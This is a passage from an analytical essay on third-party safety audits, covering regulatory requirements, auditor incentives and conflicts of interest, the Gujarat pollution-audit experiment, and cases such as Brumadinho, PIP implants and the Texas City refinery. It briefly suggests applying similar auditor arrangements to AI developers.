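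| (e) Report | The report names all team members, with their employers and qualifications. It evaluates whether the plant's procedures are adequate and whether staff follow them, lists the deficiencies, and summarises significant changes between the draft and final versions. The lead auditor signs a certification. |
| (f) Response | Within 90 days the owner responds to each finding and sets a schedule for corrections. A senior officer certifies the response under penalty of law, and the board's audit committee receives a copy. |
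| (g) Records | The plant keeps its two most recent third-party audit reports and the related records. |

PwC's accountants in Seoul might have met the requirement for training in audit technique, but they would have failed the one for experience with the process. In the signed certification, the lead auditor must also state that the audit followed a system designed to ensure that qualified personnel gathered and evaluated the information. The report has to name these people, so an accident investigator could later check whether they knew anything about the process.

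However, the competence requirements do not include a minimum number of years' experience, an examination or a minimum time on site. The plant's owner decides whether the auditor is qualified and documents the decision. Section 68.80 does not require anyone to send the report to the EPA, so an owner could hire an unsuitable auditor without the agency noticing.

The offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, has had more control over who does the audits. Under its 2010 rule, as the National Academies describe it, the bureau could examine auditors' qualifications, interview them and reject audits by those who did not meet its criteria. Operators also had to consider whether an auditor's other commitments left enough capacity for the job. This requirement at least took auditors' time into account, although it set no minimum.

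### Honeywell's plant at Geismar

The Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the DuPont accident at La Porte, has used the EPA's rule as a model. Its report on a Honeywell plant in Geismar, Louisiana, covers three releases of hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical, in less than three years. In October 2021 a gasket failure killed an operator. In January 2023 a corroded reboiler, a vessel that heats and vaporises liquid, exploded. In June 2024 a contractor was seriously injured when he opened a pipe that everyone thought was empty.

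Honeywell audited its Geismar site in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023. According to the CSB's *Three Catastrophic Hydrogen Fluoride Incidents at Honeywell Geismar* (2025), the audits led to corrective actions but did not identify or effectively address the problems behind the accidents. Honeywell already had procedures that would probably have prevented all three accidents, but staff did not follow them.

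For example, inspectors found in October 2021 that the reboiler's shell was close to the minimum safe thickness, but nobody filed the required deficiency reports. The one employee with working knowledge of its condition left in April 2022, and Honeywell never reassigned his project to replace the shell. Meanwhile, the site completed 78 other projects that had a lower priority or none.

The CSB does not blame the auditors' qualifications, and the 2020 audit took place before the inspection. But an auditor with expertise in hydrogen fluoride plants would have had good reason to ask about other problems. Before the fatal leak, the unit had no gas monitors and no paint that changes colour on contact with acid, though industry guidance strongly recommends both. Honeywell had also recommended them, so the knowledge existed within the company.

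The CSB recommended that Honeywell hire a third party to audit the whole site as soon as practicable. The EPA's rule already required a third-party audit because of the 2024 accident, but that audit was not due until 2026 and didn't have to cover staff changes, safety-related capital projects or the company's ability to cope with disruption, all of which contributed to the accidents.

Appendix E of the report sets out the qualifications for this audit. It copies the EPA's requirements on competence, conflict-of-interest statements, the two-year employment ban, the named team and the signed certification, with Honeywell's name in place of "the owner or operator". It adds the federal workplace standard for process safety to the audit's scope and leaves out the paragraph on keeping records. The recommendation goes further than the EPA's rule by requiring Honeywell to explain any finding it rejects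 and make the full report available to workers at Geismar and two other sites. The Geismar site must also report on its progress until it has dealt with every finding.

The agency's acting general counsel reported in *Board Action Report* (Messer, 2025) that Honeywell said it intended to follow the recommendations and supplied a plan and timetable. On 25 July 2025, the three board members voted to classify the response as acceptable but keep the recommendations open. They were voting on Honeywell's plan, so the vote isn't evidence that the audit took place or that the auditors were competent.

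The EPA announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule, and the CSB recorded the rule's third-party audit requirements in Appendix E in case the EPA rescinded them. The eCFR shows that section 68.80, which contains those requirements, was still in the federal regulations with its 2024 wording on 8 June 2026.

### Why the best-informed auditors are often insiders

The people who know a process best often work for the company that runs it, or used to. As auditors, they may have to judge their own work or that of colleagues and managers, but excluding all of them may leave an independent auditor who doesn't understand the plant.

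The EPA's rule deals with this by letting plant staff join the audit team under an outside leader. Retired employees can also count as independent if their only financial tie to the company is a pension or health plan. These provisions make expertise easier to find, but a leader who relies on the plant's engineers to explain an unusual process may not notice what they leave out. The audit report must document the views of the full team, which gives a dissenting member some protection.

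The same question came up offshore, where a 2010 rule required operators in US federal waters to have a safety and environmental management system and audit it at least every three years after an initial audit. Operators could use their own qualified staff or an independent third party. In September 2011 the regulator proposed requiring third parties for all these audits and barring firms from auditing systems they had developed or maintained.

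The National Academies committee, writing while the proposal was pending, preferred to involve operators as much as possible. It worried about a "compliance mentality", in which a company sees passing the inspection as its goal and safety as the inspectors' responsibility. The committee drew on a 1990 study that had concluded that third-party inspectors would probably check compliance just as well as government ones but would do nothing to change this attitude. A company that examines its own system may learn more, and its staff have more opportunity to act on what they learn.

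Another argument for internal audits is coverage, because employees are at an operator's facilities all the time. Under the industry practice that the rule adopted, each audit had to include at least 15% of those facilities. At that minimum, auditing them all would take seven audits at three-year intervals, or about 18 years from the first to the last.

The committee's argument, however, is about how to improve a company's safety culture. An internal audit can be useful to managers and still be poor evidence for a regulator or neighbour who wants to know whether a platform is safe. The committee also wanted government inspectors to remain a regular presence offshore, and the regulator to train its own auditors and certify them to a standard comparable to that for third parties.

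Honeywell's own audits at Geismar missed serious problems for years, which is evidence against relying on insiders alone. In the factory studies, auditors with more years in the job reported more violations, but teams with a member who had already audited the same factory reported fewer. Experience of a type of plant seems to help, but knowing a particular plant may make an auditor less critical or less likely to look for new problems. These results come from checks on working conditions, so they may not fully apply to chemical plants, where it takes longer to understand a site. But they support the EPA's decision to require experience of the type of plant and its processes and to put an outsider in charge.

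### A credential shows training, not performance

Qualification rules rely on courses, certificates and years of service because these are easy to check, but they are only indirect evidence of how well someone audits. In the audits that Short and colleagues studied, neither graduate degrees nor training in certification schemes such as SA8000, a standard for working conditions, had a significant effect. The data may have been too limited to reveal a modest benefit, since nearly all the auditors already had a bachelor's degree and 87% of the teams had nobody with a master's.

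In August 2012 the Italian firm RINA certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, under SA8000. Brown reports that RINA used auditors trained by Social Accountability International, the organisation behind the standard. About a month later a fire there killed 258 workers, many of them trapped behind locked doors and barred windows. Recognising either hazard takes no advanced training. The doors may have been open on the day of the audit, but bars are harder to hide, and the auditors passed the factory despite their credentials.

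Clients could pay more attention to which individual auditors they get. Managers told Short and colleagues that they chose auditing firms carefully but mostly let the firm decide whom to send. Very few clients tried to influence that choice, although they could ask for highly trained auditors and for different people on successive visits.

The researchers also suggest judging a firm by whether its different teams produce indistinguishable reports. A firm could test this by sending two teams to the same factory a few days apart, without showing the second team the first one's findings. Large differences would show that at least one report was unreliable, whatever certificates the auditors held. Close agreement would be less conclusive, because two teams from the same training programme could both miss the same hazard, such as benzene.

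## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit

An auditor who recognises a bad result still has to report it, and under the auditee-pays model an honest report may cost the auditor a client. Three quantities describe the choice. F is the future fees the auditor would lose by failing the client. The chance that someone discovers a false pass and traces it to the auditor is p. L is what the auditor would then lose in fines, other clients or its licence to work. Signing a false pass pays if

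F > p × L

In a hypothetical example, a plant will take $200,000 of future business to another auditor if it fails its audit, and the auditor would lose $1 million if caught signing a false pass. The auditor makes more money on average by reporting honestly only if the chance of being caught is above 20%. At 5%, the auditor gains an average of $150,000 from a false pass, and at 30% it loses an average of $100,000.

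F includes only the fees that depend on the verdict. If every other auditor would fail the plant too, the plant has no reason to leave and F is close to zero. A single lenient competitor is enough to raise F for all the others. The formula understates the temptation if the auditor can save money by skipping work, because that saving comes on top of F.

Presumably few auditors make this calculation explicitly, and many would refuse to sign a false report at any price. But auditors can be biased without committing fraud. Max Bazerman and other researchers have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. They may sincerely give the client the benefit of every doubt, and the threat of punishment may have less effect on them because they don't think they are cheating.

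### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began to require highly polluting plants to have an outside environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these arrangements for about half the plants in two regions and compare the results.

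Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the existing system produced unreliable information, even though its rules looked strict. Each audit team had four members with degrees in relevant sciences and engineering, and needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

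The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the reformed system had to use a randomly assigned auditor, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees whatever it found.

Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They came unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

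Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 73% of these plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% above it. The back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-check readings didn't. If the cluster had come from plants cleaning up only as much as the law requires, it should have appeared in both. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were inventing plausible numbers and not just lowering the bad ones. Investigators can look for such clusters even where nobody has done a back-check.

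The next table combines all the pollutants. The first two rows follow from the researchers' estimates, and the last two are based on the assumption that the back-checks were correct. The last two are minimums because the calculation also assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
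| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Share of passed readings that were really excessive | 34% | 8% |

Under the old system, at least a third of the passes were false. The reform reduced the gap between the compliance rates auditors reported and those found in back-checks from 29 percentage points to about 5.

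Better auditors cannot explain this, because some firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the old one. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, and they reported it more honestly when the plant was no longer their customer and someone might check their work.

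About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the researchers found no clear change in air pollution.

The evidence for this fall is weaker than the evidence for more honest reporting. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the fall, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

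The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because an honest report gave a plant a strong reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, it took its most severe measures, issuing a closure notice or cutting off the electricity, in less than 10% of cases. When they found pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

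### Which part of the reform worked

Each change in Gujarat affected a different part of the auditor's calculation.

| Change | Effect on the incentive |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Lowers F, because a plant cannot dismiss a strict auditor or look for a lenient one |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Lowers F, because the fee does not depend on the result. May raise L, because an auditor has more to lose if it is excluded from well-paid work |
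| Back-checks | Raise p |
| Pay for accuracy | Raises L by up to 17,500 rupees per audit |

The back-checks raised p by more than the 20% figure suggests. If the colleges chose readings independently, they had a 20% chance of repeating any given falsified reading, and so an 89% chance of repeating at least one when an auditor had falsified ten.

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, so every plant in the reformed system got the whole package, and they could not determine how much each change contributed. They found that the pollution levels auditors reported in the reformed system jumped at the start of the second year, just as accuracy began to affect pay, while those reported under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed that year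 could be responsible.

There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system when one of their clients had recently been back-checked, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might check those plants too.

Higher pay alone probably did little. Audit firms working under both systems could have spent the extra money on better measurements everywhere, but they still reported lower pollution at plants under the old system. The higher fee also wasn't much of a windfall. It exceeded the usual price by 21,000 rupees, but the researchers estimate that an auditor who had been taking no measurements would have had to spend another 26,000 to do the job properly.

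The changes may also depend on each other. With back-checks alone, an auditor known for leniency would still attract more clients. With a higher fee alone, the auditor could keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. With random assignment alone, an auditor on a low fee would still be tempted to skip the measurements. A regulator that adopted only the cheapest change could therefore get much less than a proportional share of the benefit.

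### From pollution readings to judgements about safety

A pollution reading is unusually easy to check. The colleges could repeat the measurement at the same outlet and compare both numbers with a legal limit. A judgement that a dam is stable or that a company manages its risks well is harder to check, because two honest engineers may choose different models and disagree. A conflicting second opinion is therefore weaker evidence that the first auditor did something wrong.

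This reduces p, the chance of detection, even if back-checks are just as frequent. Suppose a second auditor re-examines 20% of all audits but can prove only a quarter of the false passes it looks at. Then p is 5%, and in the example with $200,000 in fees and a $1 million loss, a false pass is again profitable for the first auditor.

Paying auditors for accuracy is harder still. If nobody can measure the truth soon after the audit, accuracy can only be judged by agreement with the second auditor. Auditors could then earn the bonus by guessing what most colleagues would say, and one who reported a hazard that the profession overlooks would be penalized.

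Random assignment should carry over better, because it stops a client from choosing a lenient auditor whether the auditor is measuring waste water or judging an engineering design. However, a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in complex settings. Random assignment also requires enough competent firms. Gujarat had several dozen, but few auditors may know enough about a hydrogen fluoride plant like Honeywell's.

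Many safety judgements rest partly on facts that someone else can check, such as the setting of a gas alarm or the water pressure inside a dam. Back-checks of those facts would make it riskier for an auditor to ignore or invent them, but would not show whether the whole site is safe.

### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed at an iron-ore mine owned by Vale near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, and killed 270 people. According to Vale's *Clarifications on the Dam I of the Córrego do Feijão Mine*, the dam was 86 metres high and held 11.7 million cubic metres of waste. The Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection and certification company, had twice declared the dam stable, on 13 June and 26 September 2018.

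The engineering evidence for stability was poor. Engineers measure a slope's stability by its factor of safety, which is the strength holding it in place divided by the forces pushing it towards failure. At a factor of 1, the slope is on the point of failing. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) reports a factor of 1.09 for undrained conditions, in which water cannot drain from the material fast enough to relieve the pressure.

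This left a margin of only 9%, and the calculation depended on water pressure measurements that were unreliable, according to the summary. If the material had been 10% weaker than the engineers assumed, the factor of safety would have been 0.98. Data from the inclinometers, instruments that detect movement inside a dam, were also worthless, according to the summary, because nobody had installed any of them correctly. After the collapse, Vale still maintained that the factor of safety was in line with the world's best practice and above the Brazilian reference value.

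The reason TÜV SÜD's engineers certified the dam is still in dispute. Reuters reported in February 2019 that one of them, Makoto Namba, had said in a deposition that he felt "pressured" by Vale employees to certify it. Brazilian prosecutors alleged that Vale executives had pressed Namba to declare the dam stable "or risk losing the contract", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale*. TÜV SÜD declined to comment on the allegation.

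The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)* states that TÜV SÜD's employees noticed that the dam fell short of the necessary stability factors, and reached their conclusion using a new and faulty method of calculation instead of refusing to sign. The page describes a criminal complaint that victims' relatives and two campaign groups filed in Germany, and TÜV SÜD denies its allegations.

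Missing information may also have played a part. Namba said he learned only after the January 2019 collapse about discrepancies in the dam's instrument data that Vale and its contractors had discussed by email two days before it. But those emails cannot explain declarations that TÜV SÜD had issued the previous June and September.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Vale in 2022, alleging that the company had manipulated dam safety audits since 2016 and obtained numerous fraudulent stability certificates while telling investors that all its dams had certificates of stability (SEC, 2022). Vale settled the following year for a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in repaid gains and interest (SEC, 2023). The settlement does not establish that the certificates were fraudulent, because Vale neither admitted nor denied the settled claims, and the SEC agreed not to oppose the dismissal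 of all claims that Vale had acted with fraudulent or reckless intent (Vale, 2023).

Other courts have yet to decide who was responsible. *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), from the campaigning legal organisation ECCHR, says the Brazilian criminal hearings began in February 2026. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026) lists 17 defendants and says the hearings are expected to continue into 2027. Prosecutors in Munich said in May 2026 that they expected to finish their investigation by the end of the year or early in 2027.

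TÜV SÜD also faces a civil case in Munich. More than 1,500 claimants are seeking about €600 million in compensation, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), by their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead. The court still has to hear a technical expert and witnesses, including TÜV SÜD employees.

Whatever the courts decide, the threat of liability can be a weak deterrent. Suppose a dam auditor's false declaration would come to light only if the dam collapsed, and an unstable dam had a 2% chance of collapsing during the period that matters to the auditor. To deter a false declaration, the auditor's loss (L) would have to be more than 50 times the future fees (F), or over $10 million for $200,000 in fees.

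A claim of €600 million is much larger than that, but the auditor might not have to pay it for many years. For a firm that discounts future money at 10% a year, a loss eight years away counts for less than half as much as the same loss today. A small firm may not have enough money to pay such a claim. The threat of a claim also won't deter an engineer who has persuaded himself that the dam will hold.

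### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The conflict can be sharper when the company employs the people doing the checking. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate parts of its certification work to employees of aircraft manufacturers. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. They were not third-party auditors, but they gave approvals on the regulator's behalf.

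Two of the aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight-control system called MCAS responded to a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

For an employee in this position, F includes salary, promotion and the goodwill of colleagues. An outside auditor who loses one client still has others, but an employee has only one employer. The employee can therefore be tempted to give a false pass even if nobody offers anything for it.

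However, it is hard to tell from the crashes how much delegation was at fault. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Government inspectors could not have properly assessed the system either if Boeing had misled them about how it worked. The FAA had also delegated certification work for decades while airline travel became much safer, so delegation doesn't make disasters inevitable.

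Congress kept the arrangement but changed it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and the law forbids their managers to interfere with their work. This gives the company less influence over who does the checking and makes it riskier to pressure them, although the company still pays them.

### Reputation, liability and who should choose

When Duflo and colleagues published their results in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. This model has practical advantages, because the company that creates the hazard pays for checking it, the supply of auditors can grow with demand, and no legislature has to approve funding. These advantages matter to an overstretched regulator such as Gujarat's, which was responsible for about 20,000 plants. The High Court introduced the audits there because the regulator's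 own inspections seemed to be failing.

Defenders of the model can also argue that reputation and liability keep auditors honest. A certificate is valuable only if people believe it, so an auditor who sells false passes should eventually ruin its business, and victims can sue it. Both are arguments that L is large. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, which gives the first argument some support.

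But an auditor known for inaccurate audits loses business only if its customers care whether anyone believes the certificate. In Gujarat the regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Plants kept buying them because the regulator could close a plant that did not submit one and cut off its water and electricity. If the law requires a certificate, companies will buy one even if nobody believes it, and many will prefer a cheap and lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency can win an auditor more business than a reputation for accuracy.

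The collapse of Arthur Andersen is a reason not to rely on reputation to keep auditors honest, even in a market with a few large, famous firms. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and audited Enron, a US energy company that hid large debts from its investors. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, around half of it for work other than the audit, while its worldwide revenue was about $9 billion a year. If a scandal had cost Andersen just one year's revenue, a 6% chance of detection would have made the expected loss larger than ten years of fees from Enron.

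Andersen approved Enron's accounts anyway. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and within a year Andersen had lost its clients and almost ceased to exist. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. One explanation is that F and L affected different people. Enron was a very important client to the Houston partners who handled its account, but the loss fell on tens of thousands of employees around the world who had nothing to do with Enron.

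The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee the auditors of listed companies and restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. The first change raises p and L, and the second lowers F. Three former chairmen of the SEC also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation alone would not have been enough. The state's three-year limit capped what an auditor could earn from one plant, but the next plant could also choose a lenient auditor.

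Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have a similar conflict of interest because the borrowers usually pay for the ratings. In one of two studies of this effect that Duflo and colleagues cite, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

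Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of loans or other debts. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that produced the ratings, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Neither study was an experiment, but both results are what one would expect if the prospect of fees influenced the ratings.

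Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation should work better in a concentrated market, but conclude from recent US history that even very concentrated markets do not keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight. In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general that clients would pay for ratings upfront. This makes the fee depend less on the rating, but clients can still choose which agency to hire next.

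The practical arguments for the auditee-pays model justify making companies pay for audits, but not letting each company choose its auditor. Companies could pay a levy into a central pool, and a regulator could use it to pay auditors that it assigned, without any public money. Audits of AI developers could work the same way. This arrangement would cost companies more than the cheapest audits do now, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They describe these figures as far from definitive.

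Whoever assigns the auditors also has a lot of power. A regulator under political pressure could choose lenient auditors for favoured companies, which is a good reason to assign auditors at random. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results of the Gujarat experiment, which lasted only two years, could weaken over a longer period if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

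## What auditors are not shown, and findings that change nothing

Random assignment and fixed fees remove an auditor's reason to lie, but even an honest and capable auditor depends on the auditee for access. The auditee controls entry to the site, hands over the records and often knows weeks ahead when the visit will be. AI developers have similar control over what outside evaluators see. An auditor who finds a serious problem can usually only report it, because fixing it is the auditee's job.

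### How a site can look safer than it is

A manager who gets a week's notice of an audit can unlock the fire exits, postpone a dangerous job or move unapproved materials off the site. The auditor then accurately describes conditions that may last only until the visit ends, while the certificate remains valid for months or years.

Staff can also fill in missing inspection forms or keep a second set of timesheets for auditors. An auditor who checks only whether the records are complete and consistent may find the false set more convincing than the real one. Managers can coach workers on what to say, and may not need to threaten those who believe the factory will lose its orders if it fails the audit.

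An audit's scope can leave a danger hidden even when nobody makes a false statement. A company might seek a certificate for its main factory and leave out a subcontractor's workshop where the most hazardous work is done. The auditor then has no reason to visit the workshop, and a buyer who sees the company's name on the certificate may assume it covers everything.

Records can also mislead auditors when nobody planned to deceive them. At BP's Texas City refinery, the liquid in one distillation tower was above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups over five years, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Operators did not report this practice, so an auditor reading the incident reports would not have learned of it. But the control computer had stored the readings, so an auditor who asked for the raw data could have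 found it.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants. To sell them in the European Union, it needed approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products under EU law. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company separate from TÜV SÜD, to audit its quality system. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

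TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In those ten years it never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to police that he had ordered staff to hide the unapproved silicone from the auditors. A court in Marseille convicted him and four other managers of fraud in 2013.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that its auditors could have discovered the fraud from PIP's delivery notes and invoices. A hypothetical company that makes 100,000 implants a year, with 300 grams of gel in each, needs 30 tonnes of approved gel. If it bought only 10 tonnes, most of its implants must contain something else. An auditor can make this comparison without catching anyone using the wrong gel. The company could forge the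 invoices, but the auditor could ask the supplier how much gel it had sold to the company.

In answer to questions from the German courts, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. It had to take all the necessary steps only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. But an auditor who examines neither the devices nor the business records is unlikely to find such evidence.

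One argument for the narrower duty is that most manufacturers are not frauds, and treating them all as suspects would make audits slower and more expensive. However, the court accepted that notified bodies are there to protect patients. *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, by the barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017), explains that the court left national courts to decide whether patients could hold a notified body directly liable.

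National courts disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had been given no reason to suspect PIP. In France, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but one in Paris found it negligent in 2021.

The EU had started to change its audits before these cases ended. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years. The 2017 judgment left it unclear whether they still needed to, as Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported. A new EU medical device regulation, adopted in April 2017 and in force for manufacturers since 2021, requires an unannounced visit at least once every five years, during which auditors must test a sample of devices or of material from the production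 process. For the highest-risk devices, their regular checks also include, where appropriate, comparing the quantities of materials with the number of finished devices, which is close to what Schmitt had argued for.

A few surprise visits can be more likely to expose a fraud than many announced ones. Suppose an announced visit has a 2% chance of exposing a well-hidden fraud and an unannounced one has a 50% chance. Ten annual announced visits would have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, chance of exposing it, while two unannounced visits would have a 75% chance. The 18% is probably too high, because the calculation treats the visits as independent, and a hiding place that works once will probably work again.

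### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that RINA certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi only three weeks before it caught fire on 11 September 2012. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but arson does not explain why so many workers could not get out.

RINA (2018) says that its two-stage audit was satisfactory and that the factory complied with SA8000 at the time. In its view, the evidence collected after the fire, which happened two months after the assessment, suggests that the factory no longer complied by then. Some of this is possible, since a manager can unlock a door for an auditor and lock it again the same evening. But if RINA is right, its certificate was a poor guide to conditions in the factory even a few weeks after it was issued.

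*Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) describes an SA8000 audit as an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documentation. Much of such an audit is also easy to prepare for, since a factory can have all three in order even if its exits are locked.

In 2018 a group representing victims' families, together with unions and campaign groups, complained to Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints against companies under international guidelines for responsible business. The office tries to mediate but is not a court. The complainants alleged that RINA and its subcontractor had failed to detect and act on safety and labour abuses, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA* (2018). They also wanted RINA to publish its audit report.

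The mediation failed. The Clean Clothes Campaign says RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families and required it to improve its audits. In its final statement, the Italy National Contact Point (2020) recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture, without implying liability, and check more carefully in high-risk countries and industries. An Italian trade union federation had asked the office to publish the mediator's report too, but RINA did not agree, so the report stayed confidential. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the auditors overlooked the hazards or the factory hid them.

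Campaigners also argue, in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan*, that the certificate itself did harm because it left neither the factory's owners nor its main customer, the German retailer KiK, with an incentive to make the factory safer. It is hard to prove what the owners and KiK would have done without it. But an undeserved certificate can plausibly be worse than none if it persuades a buyer not to send its own inspectors.

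### Texas City's unanswered warnings

Auditors had reported many of the problems at the Texas City refinery before the explosion there on 23 March 2005. That day, workers restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without drawing any out. A badly calibrated gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm failed. Liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found a long series of earlier warnings.

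| Date | Source of the warning | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Auditors from other BP sites | 9% of recommendations from hazard studies were still open, some of them since 1993. Some operating procedures were out of date. |
| August 2002 | A study ordered by the site director | There had been over 80 leaks of oil or gas in 2000–2001, and a major accident was a serious concern. |
| September 2003 | An audit against BP's own safety policy | Equipment was in poor condition, and managers let safety actions become overdue without intervening. |
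| March 2004 | Auditors from other BP sites | Many relief valves had no sizing calculations, a problem known for about ten years. A fifth of open safety actions were overdue. |
| January 2005 | Safety-culture consultants | Workers had an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". |
| 15 March 2005 | The refinery's own safety plan | The refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". |

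Most of these were internal checks, but Gyenes reports that an external auditor for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, had similarly criticised managers for not dealing robustly with problems that inspections and audits had found.

The 2001 and 2004 audits lasted a week each, concentrated on management systems rather than actual practice, and produced no findings that named the unit that later exploded. But the CSB concluded that BP's auditors had already identified many of the deficiencies that caused the explosion, so acting on their findings would probably have made it less likely.

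BP responded to the warnings, but often by addressing a different problem. The 2002 study recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance, mostly on infrastructure such as tanks and docks. It also recommended a further study of what the processing units needed, but nobody carried it out. When the 2003 auditors criticised a culture that tolerated exceptions to safety rules, they mainly meant that managers should deal with major risks. The refinery responded with a programme that focused largely on whether workers followed the rules. In 2004 staff recorded 48,000 observations of how people worked, but these rarely covered equipment or management.

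Money also affected which findings got attention. In the refinery's bonus scheme, cost measures counted for 50% and safety for 10%, and the only safety measure in 2003 and 2004 was the injury rate. The refinery closed 95% of its process-safety actions on time in 2002, but 79% in 2004. The manager responsible said the on-time closure rate had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. Budget pressure could also explain some of the fall. In late 2004, BP executives told the refinery to aim for a 25% cut in its 2005 budget, and the refinery's manager got less than half of the cut restored.

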